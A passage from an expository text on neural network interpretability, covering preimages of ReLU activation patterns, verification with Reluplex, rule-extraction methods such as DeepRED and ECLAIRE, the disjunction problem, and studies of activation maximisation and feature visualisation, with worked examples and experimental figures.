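- x₁ + x₂ > 0 and 3x₁ > 7x₂

The upper line describes a triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) and area 1. The lower line describes a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, −1) and (1, 3/7) and area 5/7. The square has area 4, so the pattern appears in (1 + 5/7)/4 = 3/7 of it.

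The algebra yields the pieces, but they still need a good description. Here they happen to fit together into a single region, x₁ > x₂ and 3x₁ > 7x₂. In words, x₁ is greater than x₂, and if x₂ is positive, x₁ is more than 7/3 times x₂. The shorter label "x₁ is greater than x₂" is true of every input that produces the pattern, but one in seven of the inputs that fit the label do not produce the pattern. These exceptions all have a positive x₂, so the short label would be exact in a domain where x₂ is never positive.

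The pattern's more serious flaw as an intermediate step is that it only repeats the network's conclusion, "class 1". v₂₁ and v₂₂ are never on together, because v₁₁ would have to be both above 0.4v₁₂ and below 0.2v₁₂, so y₁ exceeds y₂ exactly when v₂₁ is on. Gopinath and colleagues warn that a pattern too close to the output may cover every way of reaching an answer, which makes it uninteresting.

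The first-layer pattern "v₁₁ on, v₁₂ off" is a better premise. Its preimage is the triangle with area 1, a quarter of the square, and the pattern guarantees class 1. Neither condition is enough alone. The input (0.8, 0.6) turns both neurons on and leads to class 2, while (−1, 0) turns both off and gives two outputs of zero.

### Why a deeper pattern has many pieces

The same reasoning works for any ReLU network. If the on/off state of every neuron up to some layer is fixed, each ReLU either leaves its total unchanged or outputs zero, so the total of every neuron in those layers is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A neuron is on when its total is above zero and off when it is zero or less, so each fixed state limits the inputs to one side of a flat boundary. The inputs that meet all these limits form a *convex* region, meaning that a straight line between any two inputs in the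 region stays inside it.

A pattern in a single deeper layer does not specify which earlier neurons are on. Its preimage, the set of inputs that produce it, is therefore a union of convex regions, one for each on/off combination of the earlier neurons that can occur with the pattern. This union may not be convex. In the example network, v₂₁ is off for (−1, −0.9) and (1, 0.5) but on for their midpoint, (0, −0.2).

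With k earlier neurons, there are 2ᵏ combinations to consider. The example had four combinations, two of which contributed. In a network with 50 neurons per layer, a pattern in the fifth layer has 200 earlier neurons, which gives about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ combinations. Most of these probably match no input, but finding out which ones do takes computation.

### Digits and aircraft

There are too many combinations to check them all, so Gopinath and colleagues searched for useful patterns in two ways that take less computation. Both use Reluplex, a program that tries to prove a statement about every possible input to a ReLU network and can return a counterexample if the statement is false.

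One method records the on/off pattern of every neuron for a single input. It then removes neuron states from the pattern one layer at a time, starting with the last layer, as long as Reluplex can prove that the remaining pattern guarantees the same answer. When removing a layer's states breaks the guarantee, the method restores them and tries removing them one neuron at a time. The final pattern still fixes every neuron in the earlier layers, so its preimage is a single convex region.

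The other method uses only one layer. For many inputs, it records which of the layer's neurons are on, then learns a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions about those neurons that predicts the network's answer. Each path through the tree is a candidate pattern for Reluplex to check.

The researchers applied both methods to a network with 10 layers of 10 neurons, trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. They list 22 single-region patterns. The best pattern fitted 3,904 images, but ten fitted 12 or fewer, and one pattern for the digit 9 fixed all 100 neurons and fitted only one image. Patterns in a single layer generally fitted more images. In layer 7, one six-neuron pattern for the digit 6 fitted 5,145 images, and another for the digit 0 fitted 5,333. MNIST has an average of 6,000 training images per digit.

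To see what the patterns had in common, the researchers generated new images from inside the regions. Images from one convex region looked much alike, while images from five regions with the same layer pattern showed the same digit in different handwriting. So each region seems to correspond roughly to a way of writing the digit, and the deeper layer groups these ways of writing. We want this kind of abstraction from an intermediate step, but here it leads directly to the answer. The search makes this likely because it keeps only patterns that guarantee a particular class. It would reject a pattern for "has a loop at the bottom", since both a 6 and an 8 have one.

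Reluplex disproved some candidate patterns by finding images that followed the pattern and were close to a training image, but that the network classified as a different digit. A pattern can therefore predict the network's answer on all the recorded data without guaranteeing it for every possible input.

The second network gives turning advice to drones as part of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system. Its inputs include the distance to another aircraft, two angles and both aircraft's speeds. It has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each and outputs one of five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict". A layer-5 pattern for "clear of conflict" fitted about 109,000 of the researchers' 384,221 inputs. When they began to break the pattern into its convex regions, 5,532 of those inputs yielded 3,600 regions, or about one for every 1.5 inputs. Reluplex took a minute on average to prove each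 region, or 60 hours in total.

A list of linear inequalities is hard to read, so they also looked for boxes inside the regions, which give each input its own range. These boxes cover little of the regions. Of the 20 boxes in their appendix, 16 fix the other aircraft's heading at exactly −3.14, and the remaining four let it vary by only 0.01. One reason may be that the method maximises the sum of the ranges' widths, which doesn't stop one range from shrinking to zero. In the triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), the box with the largest sum is the bottom edge, which has no height.

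Another approach was to look for inputs that could vary freely without breaking a pattern. For one layer-2 pattern, this showed that once the distance was 48,608 and the two angles had certain values, neither aircraft's speed affected the advice. Experts on the system confirmed that this was correct and said it was new to them.

The layer-5 pattern also served as a middle step in a proof. To show that every input in some region A leads to "clear of conflict", we can prove that every input in A produces the pattern, and that the pattern always leads to that advice. Reluplex took 31 minutes to prove one such claim directly, but only seven minutes in total to prove the two halves.

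This pattern works like an intermediate proposition, since it follows from a statement about the input and implies a statement about the answer. But nobody has said what it means, and its only description is long, because the proof succeeded only after the researchers had fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. For two other claims, no single pattern covered region A, and they had to divide the proof into many parallel jobs. Still, the direct method had failed to prove one of these claims after 12 hours, whereas the longest of the final jobs took 2 hours and 10 minutes.

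### Rewriting hidden conditions as rules

Rule extraction gives up the proof and learns from examples instead. It treats conditions on hidden neurons as temporary terms, which it rewrites layer by layer until only conditions on the inputs remain. Most of the methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed suit networks with few layers. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED* (2016), extended an earlier method for one hidden layer to any number of them:

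1. Run the network on the training examples and record every activation.
2. Learn a decision tree that predicts the answer from the last hidden layer. One path through it might give the rule "if h₂ > 0.5 and h₁ ≤ 0.6, then class 1".
3. Treat each condition in the rules, such as h₂ > 0.5, as a new yes/no question, and learn a tree that answers it from the layer before.
4. Repeat until the conditions are about the inputs.
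5. Substitute the rules into one another, deleting contradictory rules and redundant conditions.

This procedure also sets the thresholds of the hidden patterns, so the interpreter doesn't have to guess them. The tree learner picks thresholds that help predict a condition already used in the next layer.

The problem with substitution is that it multiplies the number of rules. Suppose any of N₁ rules makes h₂ > 0.5 true, and any of N₂ rules makes h₁ ≤ 0.6 true. To rewrite a rule that needs both conditions, we have to combine each of the N₁ rules with each of the N₂, which gives N₁·N₂ rules. The number grows very quickly over several layers. If every condition is replaced by three rules with two conditions each, a single rule with two conditions becomes 9 rules after one substitution, 729 after two and 4,782,969 after three, before any deletions.

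Zilke and colleagues tried DeepRED on five small networks. About 46% of the runs failed because they used more than 10 GB of memory or took longer than 24 hours. One of the networks had just 15 hidden neurons and distinguished 1s from other digits in MNIST. Only 4 of its 21 runs finished, and they did so only because the researchers had first removed the less important pixels.

One of DeepRED's successes was on a hand-built network that determines whether an odd number of its eight inputs are on. Given 150 of the 256 possible input combinations, DeepRED found rules that reproduced the network perfectly, while a decision tree learned without the hidden layers did no better than chance. But any correct set of rules of this form needs 128 rules with eight conditions each. A reader would struggle to notice that these 1,024 conditions amount to "an odd number of inputs are on".

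REM-D, a later version of DeepRED, uses a better tree learner and saves memory by substituting rules as soon as it has learned them, but the number of rules still multiplies. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) presents ECLAIRE, a method that avoids this by replacing a whole premise at once.

For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE learns rules that predict the answer from that layer. It then takes a rule's whole premise, say "h₂ > 0.5 and h₁ ≤ 0.6", checks which training examples make it true, and learns rules that predict from the inputs whether the premise is true. If one premise takes N₁ input rules and another takes N₂, together they add N₁ + N₂ rules to the final list. Errors also have less chance to build up, since ECLAIRE goes from each hidden layer to the inputs in one step.

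For our purposes, the most useful part of ECLAIRE is the intermediate set of input rules it produces for each premise. A premise is a hidden pattern, so these rules approximately describe the pattern's preimage. The final list of rules leaves out the hidden patterns and links inputs directly to answers.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the three methods, using their own version of DeepRED with the newer tree learner. They measured *fidelity*, the share of test inputs for which the rules and the network give the same answer. Each cell below gives the fidelity, the number of rules and the run time in seconds, averaged over five splits of the data. The last column is for a decision tree trained to predict the network's answers from the inputs alone.

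| Task | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE | Tree without hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 88.1%; 9,150; 391 s | 88.2%; 3,337; 116 s | 91.4%; 87; 4 s | 53%; 1; 0.2 s |
| Breast tumour type | 92.3%; 4,141; 329 s | 92.3%; 1,573; 155 s | 94.7%; 48; 61 s | 93%; 22; 21 s |
| Gamma rays | 81%; 5,143; 708 s | 81.1%; 3,617; 356 s | 87.4%; 396; 58 s | 85.4%; 58; 3 s |
| Neutrinos | 86.4%; 263; 3,983 s | 87.3%; 1,183; 2,981 s | 94.6%; 1,485; 2,931 s | 94.1%; 151; 87 s |
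| Letters | 4.1%; 16,203; 2,849 s | 4%; 13,144; 1,577 s | 55.7%; 1,219; 473 s | 60.3%; 468; 5 s |

ECLAIRE had the highest fidelity of the three rule-extraction methods on all five tasks, and usually needed far fewer rules and much less time. The exception was the neutrino data, where DeepRED and REM-D finished within the six-hour limit only after heavy pruning, which kept their rule lists short but lowered their fidelity. For every method, the researchers reported the setting that did best on the test data, so all these figures are probably a little optimistic.

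The last column shows that, except on the exclusive-or task, the tree learned without the hidden layers came within about two percentage points of ECLAIRE or beat it, with fewer rules. High fidelity is therefore poor evidence that a set of rules reflects the network's own intermediate steps. The clinic's two networks could not have been distinguished by fidelity either.

The hidden layers do help on the exclusive-or task. Each example consists of ten random numbers between 0 and 1, and the class depends on whether exactly one of the first two is above 0.5. Neither of these two numbers is informative alone, so a tree that splits on one number at a time has no useful first split, but the hidden layers have already combined them. ECLAIRE's rules rarely use the other eight numbers, whereas many of the rules from DeepRED and REM-D do. Still, ECLAIRE uses an average of 87 rules to describe a pattern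 that can be stated in one sentence.

### Keeping the hidden conditions

For the network with eight inputs, we could avoid the 1,024 conditions by keeping some intermediate results. We would pair up the inputs and check whether exactly one in each pair is on, then do the same with the four results, and again with the two that remain. This takes seven comparisons, each with two rules of two conditions, so 14 rules with 28 conditions replace 128 rules with 1,024. Intermediate steps shorten an argument because later steps can use a result without spelling it out again.

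Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, keep the hidden conditions for this kind of reason. Their system extracts rules layer by layer, much as DeepRED does, but it skips the substitution and leaves the hidden conditions in a logic program. They demonstrate it on a network that computes the exclusive-or of two inputs, with hidden layers of four and two neurons. Write p for one of the neurons in the first hidden layer and q for one in the second. The extracted program amounts to this:

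- If both inputs are 0, then p ≤ 0.223.
- If both inputs are 1, then p > 0.746.
- If p ≤ 0.223 or p > 0.746, then q ≤ −0.372.
- If q ≤ −0.372, the answer is 0. Otherwise, it is 1.

We can read a low p as "both inputs are off", a high p as "both inputs are on", and a low q as "the inputs agree". The program is then a short, valid argument in which every step has a meaning, and it's correct for all four inputs.

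However, the rules don't fully describe how the network computes its answer. A neuron can only rise or only fall as any one of its inputs increases, so p alone can't make q low at both ends of p's range. Other neurons in the first hidden layer must contribute, and the rules omit them because p alone was enough to predict q on the four inputs. The thresholds also have no margin, since −0.372 is exactly q's activation when both inputs are 1, and 0.223 is exactly p's activation when both are 0. This doesn't matter with four possible inputs, but with continuous ones, a tiny change could put an input on the wrong side of a threshold.

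Trieu and Son also tested xDNN(ASP) on the ten-number exclusive-or task. The best program was correct for 94% of inputs, compared with 96.3% for the network it came from. When they ran the competing methods on the same networks, xDNN(ASP) was consistently more accurate, and ECLAIRE's accuracy on one network varied from about 65% to 99.5% between splits of the data. On a harder task, where the class depends on three of the ten numbers, the best program was correct for 83.4% of inputs and its network for 91.9%.

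Trieu and Son define fidelity by comparing the program's accuracy with the network's, which is weaker than checking whether the two give the same answers. With accuracies of 94% and 96.3%, the program and the network could disagree on as many as 9.7% of inputs if they made their mistakes on different ones. The networks in the ten-number exclusive-or test had only one hidden layer, so that test did not show whether hidden conditions from several layers can form an accurate chain. The program also grows in proportion to the network, and Trieu and Son accept that a person may find it hard to inspect.

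### Which layers have short rules

Keeping the hidden conditions helps only if each has a reasonably short rule. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, examined this one layer at a time, describing each neuron in terms of the layer just before it. They used *M-of-N rules*, which hold when at least M out of N conditions are true. These rules suit neurons because a neuron also adds up contributions and compares the total with a threshold. For instance, the neuron that needed 184,756 clauses in McCulloch and Pitts's notation can be written as a single 10-of-20 rule.

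Their method sets a threshold for the neuron and for each neuron that feeds into it. It orders the latter by the size of their weights and, for each N, tries every M with the first N of them. The best rule is the one with the lowest value of

error + β × complexity,

where the error is the share of inputs for which the rule is wrong about the neuron, and β determines how heavily a complex rule counts against itself. For one neuron in a network trained on pictures of clothing, the rule went from 5-of-13 to 3-of-4 to 1-of-1 as β increased, and the error of the 1-of-1 rule was about five times that of the 5-of-13 rule.

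For the final layer of image networks, which produces the class probabilities, rules using as few as 3 of 128 units often exceeded 99% accuracy. For the inner layers, however, Odense and d'Avila Garcez often found no rule that was both simple and accurate enough. They suggest that rule extraction may be impossible as a general way of explaining a network's internal logic.

If so, the best rules are available next to the conclusion, where we need them least. But the finding depends partly on how Odense and d'Avila Garcez measure complexity. They count the conditions in a rule after writing out all its alternatives, which gives M times the number of ways to choose M conditions from N. By this measure, a 10-of-20 rule has 1,847,560 conditions, the most possible for an M-of-N rule with 20 inputs, even though most people would find "at least ten of the twenty" easy to understand.

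Their rules are also hard to join together, because the method chooses thresholds separately for each neuron it describes. For example, it may describe what makes a neuron exceed 0.1, while the rule for the next layer depends on whether the same neuron exceeds 0.4. The conclusion of one rule would then not match the premise of the next, even if every rule were short and accurate. DeepRED and xDNN(ASP) avoid this by taking each condition from a later layer's rule and explaining exactly that condition.

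### When the exact answer is too large to read

An exact preimage is readable when few neurons come before the pattern and the inputs have familiar meanings. The example network has two neurons before the pattern, and its answer fits in a sentence. In deeper networks, the number of regions soon becomes too large, and even a single region can be unreadable. In an MNIST network, each inequality can have 784 coefficients, one for each pixel. A pattern that fixes 20 neurons gives up to 15,680 coefficients, none of which refers to a stroke or a loop. A single box from the aircraft network is much easier to understand because we already know what "distance" and "speed" mean.

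Even when nobody can read the preimage, we can use exact methods to check a description of it that the interpreter proposes. A program such as Reluplex tries to prove that every input that fits the description produces the pattern. If the proof fails, the program may return an input that fits the description but doesn't produce the pattern. For the pattern "v₂₁ on, v₂₂ off" and the description "x₁ is greater than x₂", it could return (0.8, 0.6), which would show that the description needs a further condition when x₂ is positive. A proof in the other direction, from the pattern to the description, would show that the description covers every input that produces the pattern.

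For this, the interpreter has to write the statement as a condition on the input numbers. That's easy for "the distance is over 30,000", but nobody has an exact formula in terms of pixels for "has a loop at the bottom". A proof about all possible images also has to cover every combination of pixel values, and nearly all of these look like random noise. A label that is right for every handwritten digit could fail the check because of images that no one would give the network. To exclude them, the interpreter would need a formula for "looks like a handwritten digit", which is about as hard to write as a formula for the task the network learned.

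## Finding the inputs that generate a pattern strongly

An interpreter who can't read a whole preimage can look at a small part of it, usually the inputs that produce the pattern most strongly, such as the ten photographs that activate a neuron most.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) suggested in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* that an input that activates a neuron as much as possible could be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing", meaning a rough first approximation. There is also a philosophical argument against equating a neuron's meaning with its whole preimage (all the inputs that activate it), because the neuron could then never be wrong.

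### Error and the disjunction problem

McCulloch and Pitts's heat neuron illustrates the difficulty. A brief cold touch makes it fire, so the person feels heat although nothing hot has touched the skin. The neuron's exact proposition is "something hot touched the skin a moment ago, or a cold touch has just ended", which is true in this case. If a neuron's meaning includes everything that triggers it, the feeling of heat is not an illusion, although we would normally call it one.

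The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem* in his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*. Suppose a mental state means "horse" because horses cause it. A cow on a dark night may cause it too. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "horse or cow on a dark night", and someone who takes a cow for a horse has made no mistake.

If we define a neuron's meaning by the inputs that activate it most strongly, we can count its weaker responses as errors. For example, if horses activate a neuron strongly and cows only weakly, we can say that it means "horse" and that it responds to cows by mistake. This works only if correct responses are stronger than mistaken ones, and nothing ensures that. McCulloch and Pitts's neurons have no degrees of activation, so the heat neuron fires just as strongly for a cold touch as for a hot one. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) observed in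 *Don't trust your eyes* that synthetic images usually activate a neuron in an image network much more strongly than photographs do. If the strongest inputs determined the meaning, a cat neuron would represent these odd images and would respond to real cats only by mistake.

Correct responses can also be weak. In the two-layer network from the previous section, v₂₁ = ReLU(0.5v₁₁ − 0.2v₁₂), with v₁₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and v₁₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). When both inputs lie between −1 and 1, (1, −1) activates v₂₁ most strongly, at 1. Every input that activates it to at least 0.8 has a positive x₁ and a negative x₂, so the strong inputs suggest the label "x₁ is positive and x₂ is negative". But (−0.5, −0.9) also switches the neuron on, at 0.2. The network computes correctly for this input and answers "class 1", as it does for (1, −1). The label doesn't fit 5 in 12 of the inputs that switch v₂₁ on, including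 this one, so treating it as the neuron's meaning would wrongly class the responses to them as mistakes.

It is also unclear how high an activation must be to count as "strong". The label above fits every input with an activation above 0.5 but not every input with an activation above 0.3, and the network uses neither threshold.

The philosopher Fred Dretske suggested another way to separate mistakes from correct responses. On his view, only what causes a state while it is being learned determines its meaning. This idea is easier to apply to networks than to people, because a network's training has a definite end. However, training penalises only errors in the output, so a neuron can respond to the wrong kind of input throughout training without being corrected.

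Fodor's own solution is *asymmetric dependence*. Cows cause the "horse" state only because horses do, but horses would still cause it if cows did not. In a network, however, both links may run through the same weights. If a neuron responds to cats and foxes because both have pointed ears, neither response depends on the other, and "pointed ears" is a better label than "cat" or "fox". Cammarata similarly reinterpreted the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V-shaped contours, replacing a disjunction with a single condition. This approach would not help with a neuron whose triggers have nothing in common.

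Teleological theories hold that a state means what evolution or learning selected it to detect. Under these theories, a response that doesn't serve that function is a mistake. For a network, this is a reason to examine how later layers use an activation, which can't be learned from its strength alone.

The exact preimage of a pattern contains every input that produces it, but a label in words may not fit all of those inputs. When one doesn't fit, either the label is wrong or the neuron has activated in error, and we can't tell which from the size of the activation. Inputs that activate the neuron strongly are therefore a good way to come up with a label, but a poor standard for judging whether it is right.

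### Ranking real inputs

The simplest way to find strong inputs is to search a dataset:

1. Run the network on every input and record the neuron's activation.
2. Sort the inputs by activation.
3. Keep the first few, often nine or ten.
4. Look for something that they share.

Many image networks apply the same neuron at every position in the picture. Researchers usually average its activations across positions and treat the result as the activation of one *unit*.

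Erhan and colleagues pointed out that searching a dataset for the inputs that most activate a unit gives no rule for how many inputs to keep or how to combine them. The search also doesn't show which part of an input matters. If a unit responds to feathers, the photographs that activate it most strongly will mostly show birds, so it could equally seem to respond to beaks, claws or blue sky. The search can find only inputs that are in the dataset.

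### Building an input by gradient ascent

Erhan and colleagues also searched beyond existing images, starting from random pixels and changing them step by step to raise the activation. They used the *gradient*, which measures how fast the activation rises as each input number increases. *Gradient ascent* moves the input a short way in the direction of the gradient, computes the gradient again and repeats. Erhan and colleagues named the method *activation maximisation*, and researchers call the resulting images *feature visualisations*.

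We can apply the method to v₂₁. At (0.2, −0.1), both first-layer neurons are on, so v₂₁ = 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂ and the gradient is (0.3, −0.7). At each step, we add half the gradient to the input.

| Step | Input | Gradient | v₂₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.2, −0.1) | (0.3, −0.7) | 0.13 |
| 1 | (0.35, −0.45) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.40 |
| 2 | (0.6, −0.7) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.65 |
| 3 | (0.85, −0.95) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.90 |
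| 4 | (1.1, −1.2), moved back to (1, −1) | | 1 |

The gradient changes after the first step because v₁₂ switches off. At step 4, the input leaves the square, so we return it to the nearest point inside.

Without such a limit, the search would never end. The network has no biases, so multiplying both inputs by 10 also multiplies v₂₁ by 10. The input (10, −10) gives 10, and (1000, −1000) gives 1000. A survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), states the goal as finding the input that maximises the activation, with no bound, and for this network no such input exists. Erhan and colleagues' version does have a bound:

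maximise h(**x**) subject to ‖**x**‖ = ρ.

Here h(**x**) is the neuron's activation for the input **x**, ‖**x**‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of **x**, and ρ is a fixed length. After each step, they rescaled the image to the average length of the images in the dataset.

The choice of bound can change the result. For v₂₁, fixing the length gives the same direction as the square does, with x₂ = −x₁. But for a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + 0.1x₂), the square gives (1, 1), as if both inputs mattered equally. Fixing the length at 1 gives about (0.995, 0.0995), which correctly reflects that x₁ matters ten times as much. However, a fixed length doesn't keep individual pixels within their normal range. Erhan and colleagues tried adding that restriction for handwritten digits, but left it out because the results were worse. A synthetic input can therefore lie outside the input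 domain for which we want an interpretation.

The starting point can also matter. At (0.5, 0.4), v₂₁ is off and small changes leave it at zero, so its gradient gives no direction. Erhan and colleagues avoided such problems by maximising the neuron's total before the final function. At (0.5, 0.4), the total is −0.13 and its gradient is (0.3, −0.7). Adding half of this gradient to the input switches the neuron on. They also tried nine random starts for each neuron and were surprised that most led to roughly the same image, but their networks were small and processed only digits or patches of 12 by 12 pixels.

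On networks trained on photographs, plain gradient ascent tends to produce images that look like noise. Researchers therefore often subtract a penalty, called a *regulariser*, and maximise

h(**x**) − λR(**x**),

where R(**x**) is high for images they want to avoid and λ sets how much this counts. Suppose R(**x**) is the squared length of the input. For v₂₁, λ = 0.25 then gives (1, −1), while λ = 0.5 gives (0.5, −0.5). The penalty also makes a separate bound unnecessary in this case.

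More elaborate regularisers make the images easier to recognise. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several of them. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* searched among the images that a second network, a trained image generator, could produce. The results look almost real. But the more a method is designed to produce natural-looking images, the harder it is to tell which details the neuron responds to and which come from the regulariser or the generator.

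A single image also can't show everything that activates a polysemantic unit. One remedy is to generate several images together and add a reward for differences between them. If this reward is too large, the images no longer activate the unit strongly. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, looked for the largest reward at which the synthetic images still activated the unit at least as strongly as every photograph in the dataset. They had to repeat this search for each unit, because the best setting could differ even between two units in the same layer.

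### Do strong inputs help people predict activations?

If the inputs that activate a unit strongly show what it responds to, they should help people predict its response to new images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible, then picked which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made with a popular method from Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017).

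The ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic references. With photographs, they were right 92% of the time and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. Without references, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, these figures fell to about 65% and 73%. People with experience of such networks did no better than others.

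So people can learn about a unit from the inputs that activate it strongly, without using gradient ascent. But the task was easy by design, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activations. Participants also never had to say what the unit meant, so they could succeed by matching a colour or a texture without having in mind any statement that could serve as a premise.

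Synthetic images might help isolate the cause of an activation, such as a dog's eye rather than the whole face. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering part of the image. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

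Each of the five groups in this experiment had 50 online participants. Those who saw synthetic references were right in 67% to 68% of cases. Those who saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch were right in 66% to 67%. People with no references still reached 60%, and always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have given 63%. The references added only about seven percentage points to what people could guess from the photograph alone. A square of fixed size is a crude way to remove a feature, which may have lowered all the scores. Still, there was no sign that synthetic images isolate causes better than photographs do.

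The 2023 study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the first task on 767 units from nine image networks. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from about one million to 400 million images. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% on every network, and slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet. They also scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images on every network where the researchers tried both.

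They then made the task harder for two of the networks by taking the strongly activating test photograph from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. The reference images stayed the same. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell close to chance with synthetic images. With photographs, it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes were not always easy to predict at lower percentiles.

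By default, the reference photographs were the 180 that generated the pattern most strongly, from a collection of about a million. What people learned from them did not transfer well even to the rest of the top 1%. This is probably the most important result of the three studies for anyone who wants to find intermediate propositions.

To the objection that photographs that activate a unit less strongly might be a different kind of input, Zimmermann and colleagues replied that activations form a smooth distribution without separate peaks. However, they show this for 15 units in GoogLeNet, which was not one of the two networks in the harder test. A smooth distribution could also come from a mixture in which cats produce the strongest activations and dogs gradually replace them at lower levels. Either way, a label that describes only the strongest inputs leaves out much of what produces the pattern.

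### The same neuron in different datasets

The experiments above used one collection of photographs, so they could not show whether another dataset would suggest a different meaning. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested this on BERT, a 2018 language model. They recorded the 768 numbers that its final layer produces for a sentence and treated each number as a neuron. Their 624,712 sentences came from four sources: questions on Quora, Wikipedia passages written for a question-answering task, a random selection from Wikipedia, and novels.

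Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each of three datasets, but the three meanings differed. The Quora questions that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, the sentences that activated it most described events and began with a date, as in "On 15 September 1940". In the novels, they described people pulling things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

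To see how common this was, the researchers showed annotators lists of ten sentences without telling them how the sentences were chosen. Two annotators judged each list, and both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, compared with 14% of the lists of random sentences. But they also both found a pattern in 82% of the lists for random directions, and there is no reason to think random directions are steps of the network's computation. Across the four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

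Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. First, each dataset covers a narrow range of language and occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. Second, similar sentences lie close together within each region, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to resemble one another. In the same way, the northernmost houses in a town are often on the same street, but "north" doesn't mean that street, and the street will be different in the next town. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator averaged 0.56 patterns per list and another averaged 1.6.

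The study may exaggerate the problem for other kinds of neurons. The numbers in BERT's final layer don't come directly from a function such as ReLU that acts on each neuron separately, so there was less reason to expect individual neurons there to have a meaning. The similar results for neurons and random directions fit this explanation. Still, the study shows that a convincing list of inputs that generate a pattern strongly is weak evidence that the pattern is a step in the network's computation.

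Work from 2026 supports this caution. For example, Gerasimov and colleagues obtained good descriptions for features of an untrained GPT-2. A short list can also miss whole kinds of input. *NeuronScope* found that the texts that activate a Llama neuron fall into several clusters, and the ten strongest texts for such a neuron may all come from one cluster.

### Synthetic images that take a different route

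Synthetic images don't depend on a dataset in the same way, but they raise a different problem. Geirhos and colleagues showed that a network can treat them differently from photographs. They built a small circuit around two existing units, one for feathers (F) and one for doughnuts (D). A third unit, E, had learned to output 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. With k as a very large number, the circuit amounts to this:

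B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = ReLU(B + C)

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but visualising it with gradient ascent produces a doughnut. The researchers built such circuits for the whole last layer of GoogLeNet, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

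This required deliberate tampering, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary GoogLeNet. They took the synthetic images for units in the last layer, each of which stands for a known class, and compared the activations these images produced in earlier layers with those from photographs of the same class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The synthetic images scored near 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

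A synthetic image of a cat can thus activate the "cat" unit strongly without producing the intermediate patterns that photographs of cats produce. If we used the synthetic image to reconstruct the network's argument, we might include premises that the network doesn't use when it processes a photograph of a cat. The experiment covers one network and one visualisation method. We should expect some difference in the early layers, since synthetic images have unusual colours and textures, but the mismatch extends into layers that researchers associate with parts of objects, where we would look for intermediate propositions.

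Geirhos and colleagues also proved a more general limit. Even if we know a function's highest and lowest values and an input that produces each, we can't guarantee a useful prediction for any other input unless we know a lot more about the function. In the worst case, we can't do better than guessing the midpoint between those two values every time.

Someone who saw only the strongest and weakest inputs of two different neurons might not be able to tell them apart. For example, on the square where x₁ and x₂ range from −1 to 1, v₂₁ and the neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) both have their highest activation, 1, at (1, −1), and both are 0 at (−1, 1). But v₂₁ is on for 3/7 of the square and the other neuron for only 1/8. At (−0.5, −0.9), v₂₁ is on and the other neuron is off.

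The theorem limits what we can guarantee in the worst case, and trained networks may be more regular than that. It also applies only to a single maximum and minimum, so an interpreter can avoid the limit by observing more inputs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network rather than to confirm an interpretation, and combining them with other methods, including real examples.

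### Looking beyond the strongest inputs

We can remedy all these failures by collecting a wider range of inputs before settling on a label. For v₂₁, we can divide the activations into five equal bands and check whether the label "x₁ is positive and x₂ is negative" fits the inputs in each.

| Activation of v₂₁ | Share of all inputs that switch v₂₁ on | Share of the band that fits the label |
|---|---|---|
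| Above 0, up to 0.2 | 36% | 17% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 28% | 62% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20% | 94% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 12% | 100% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 4% | 100% |

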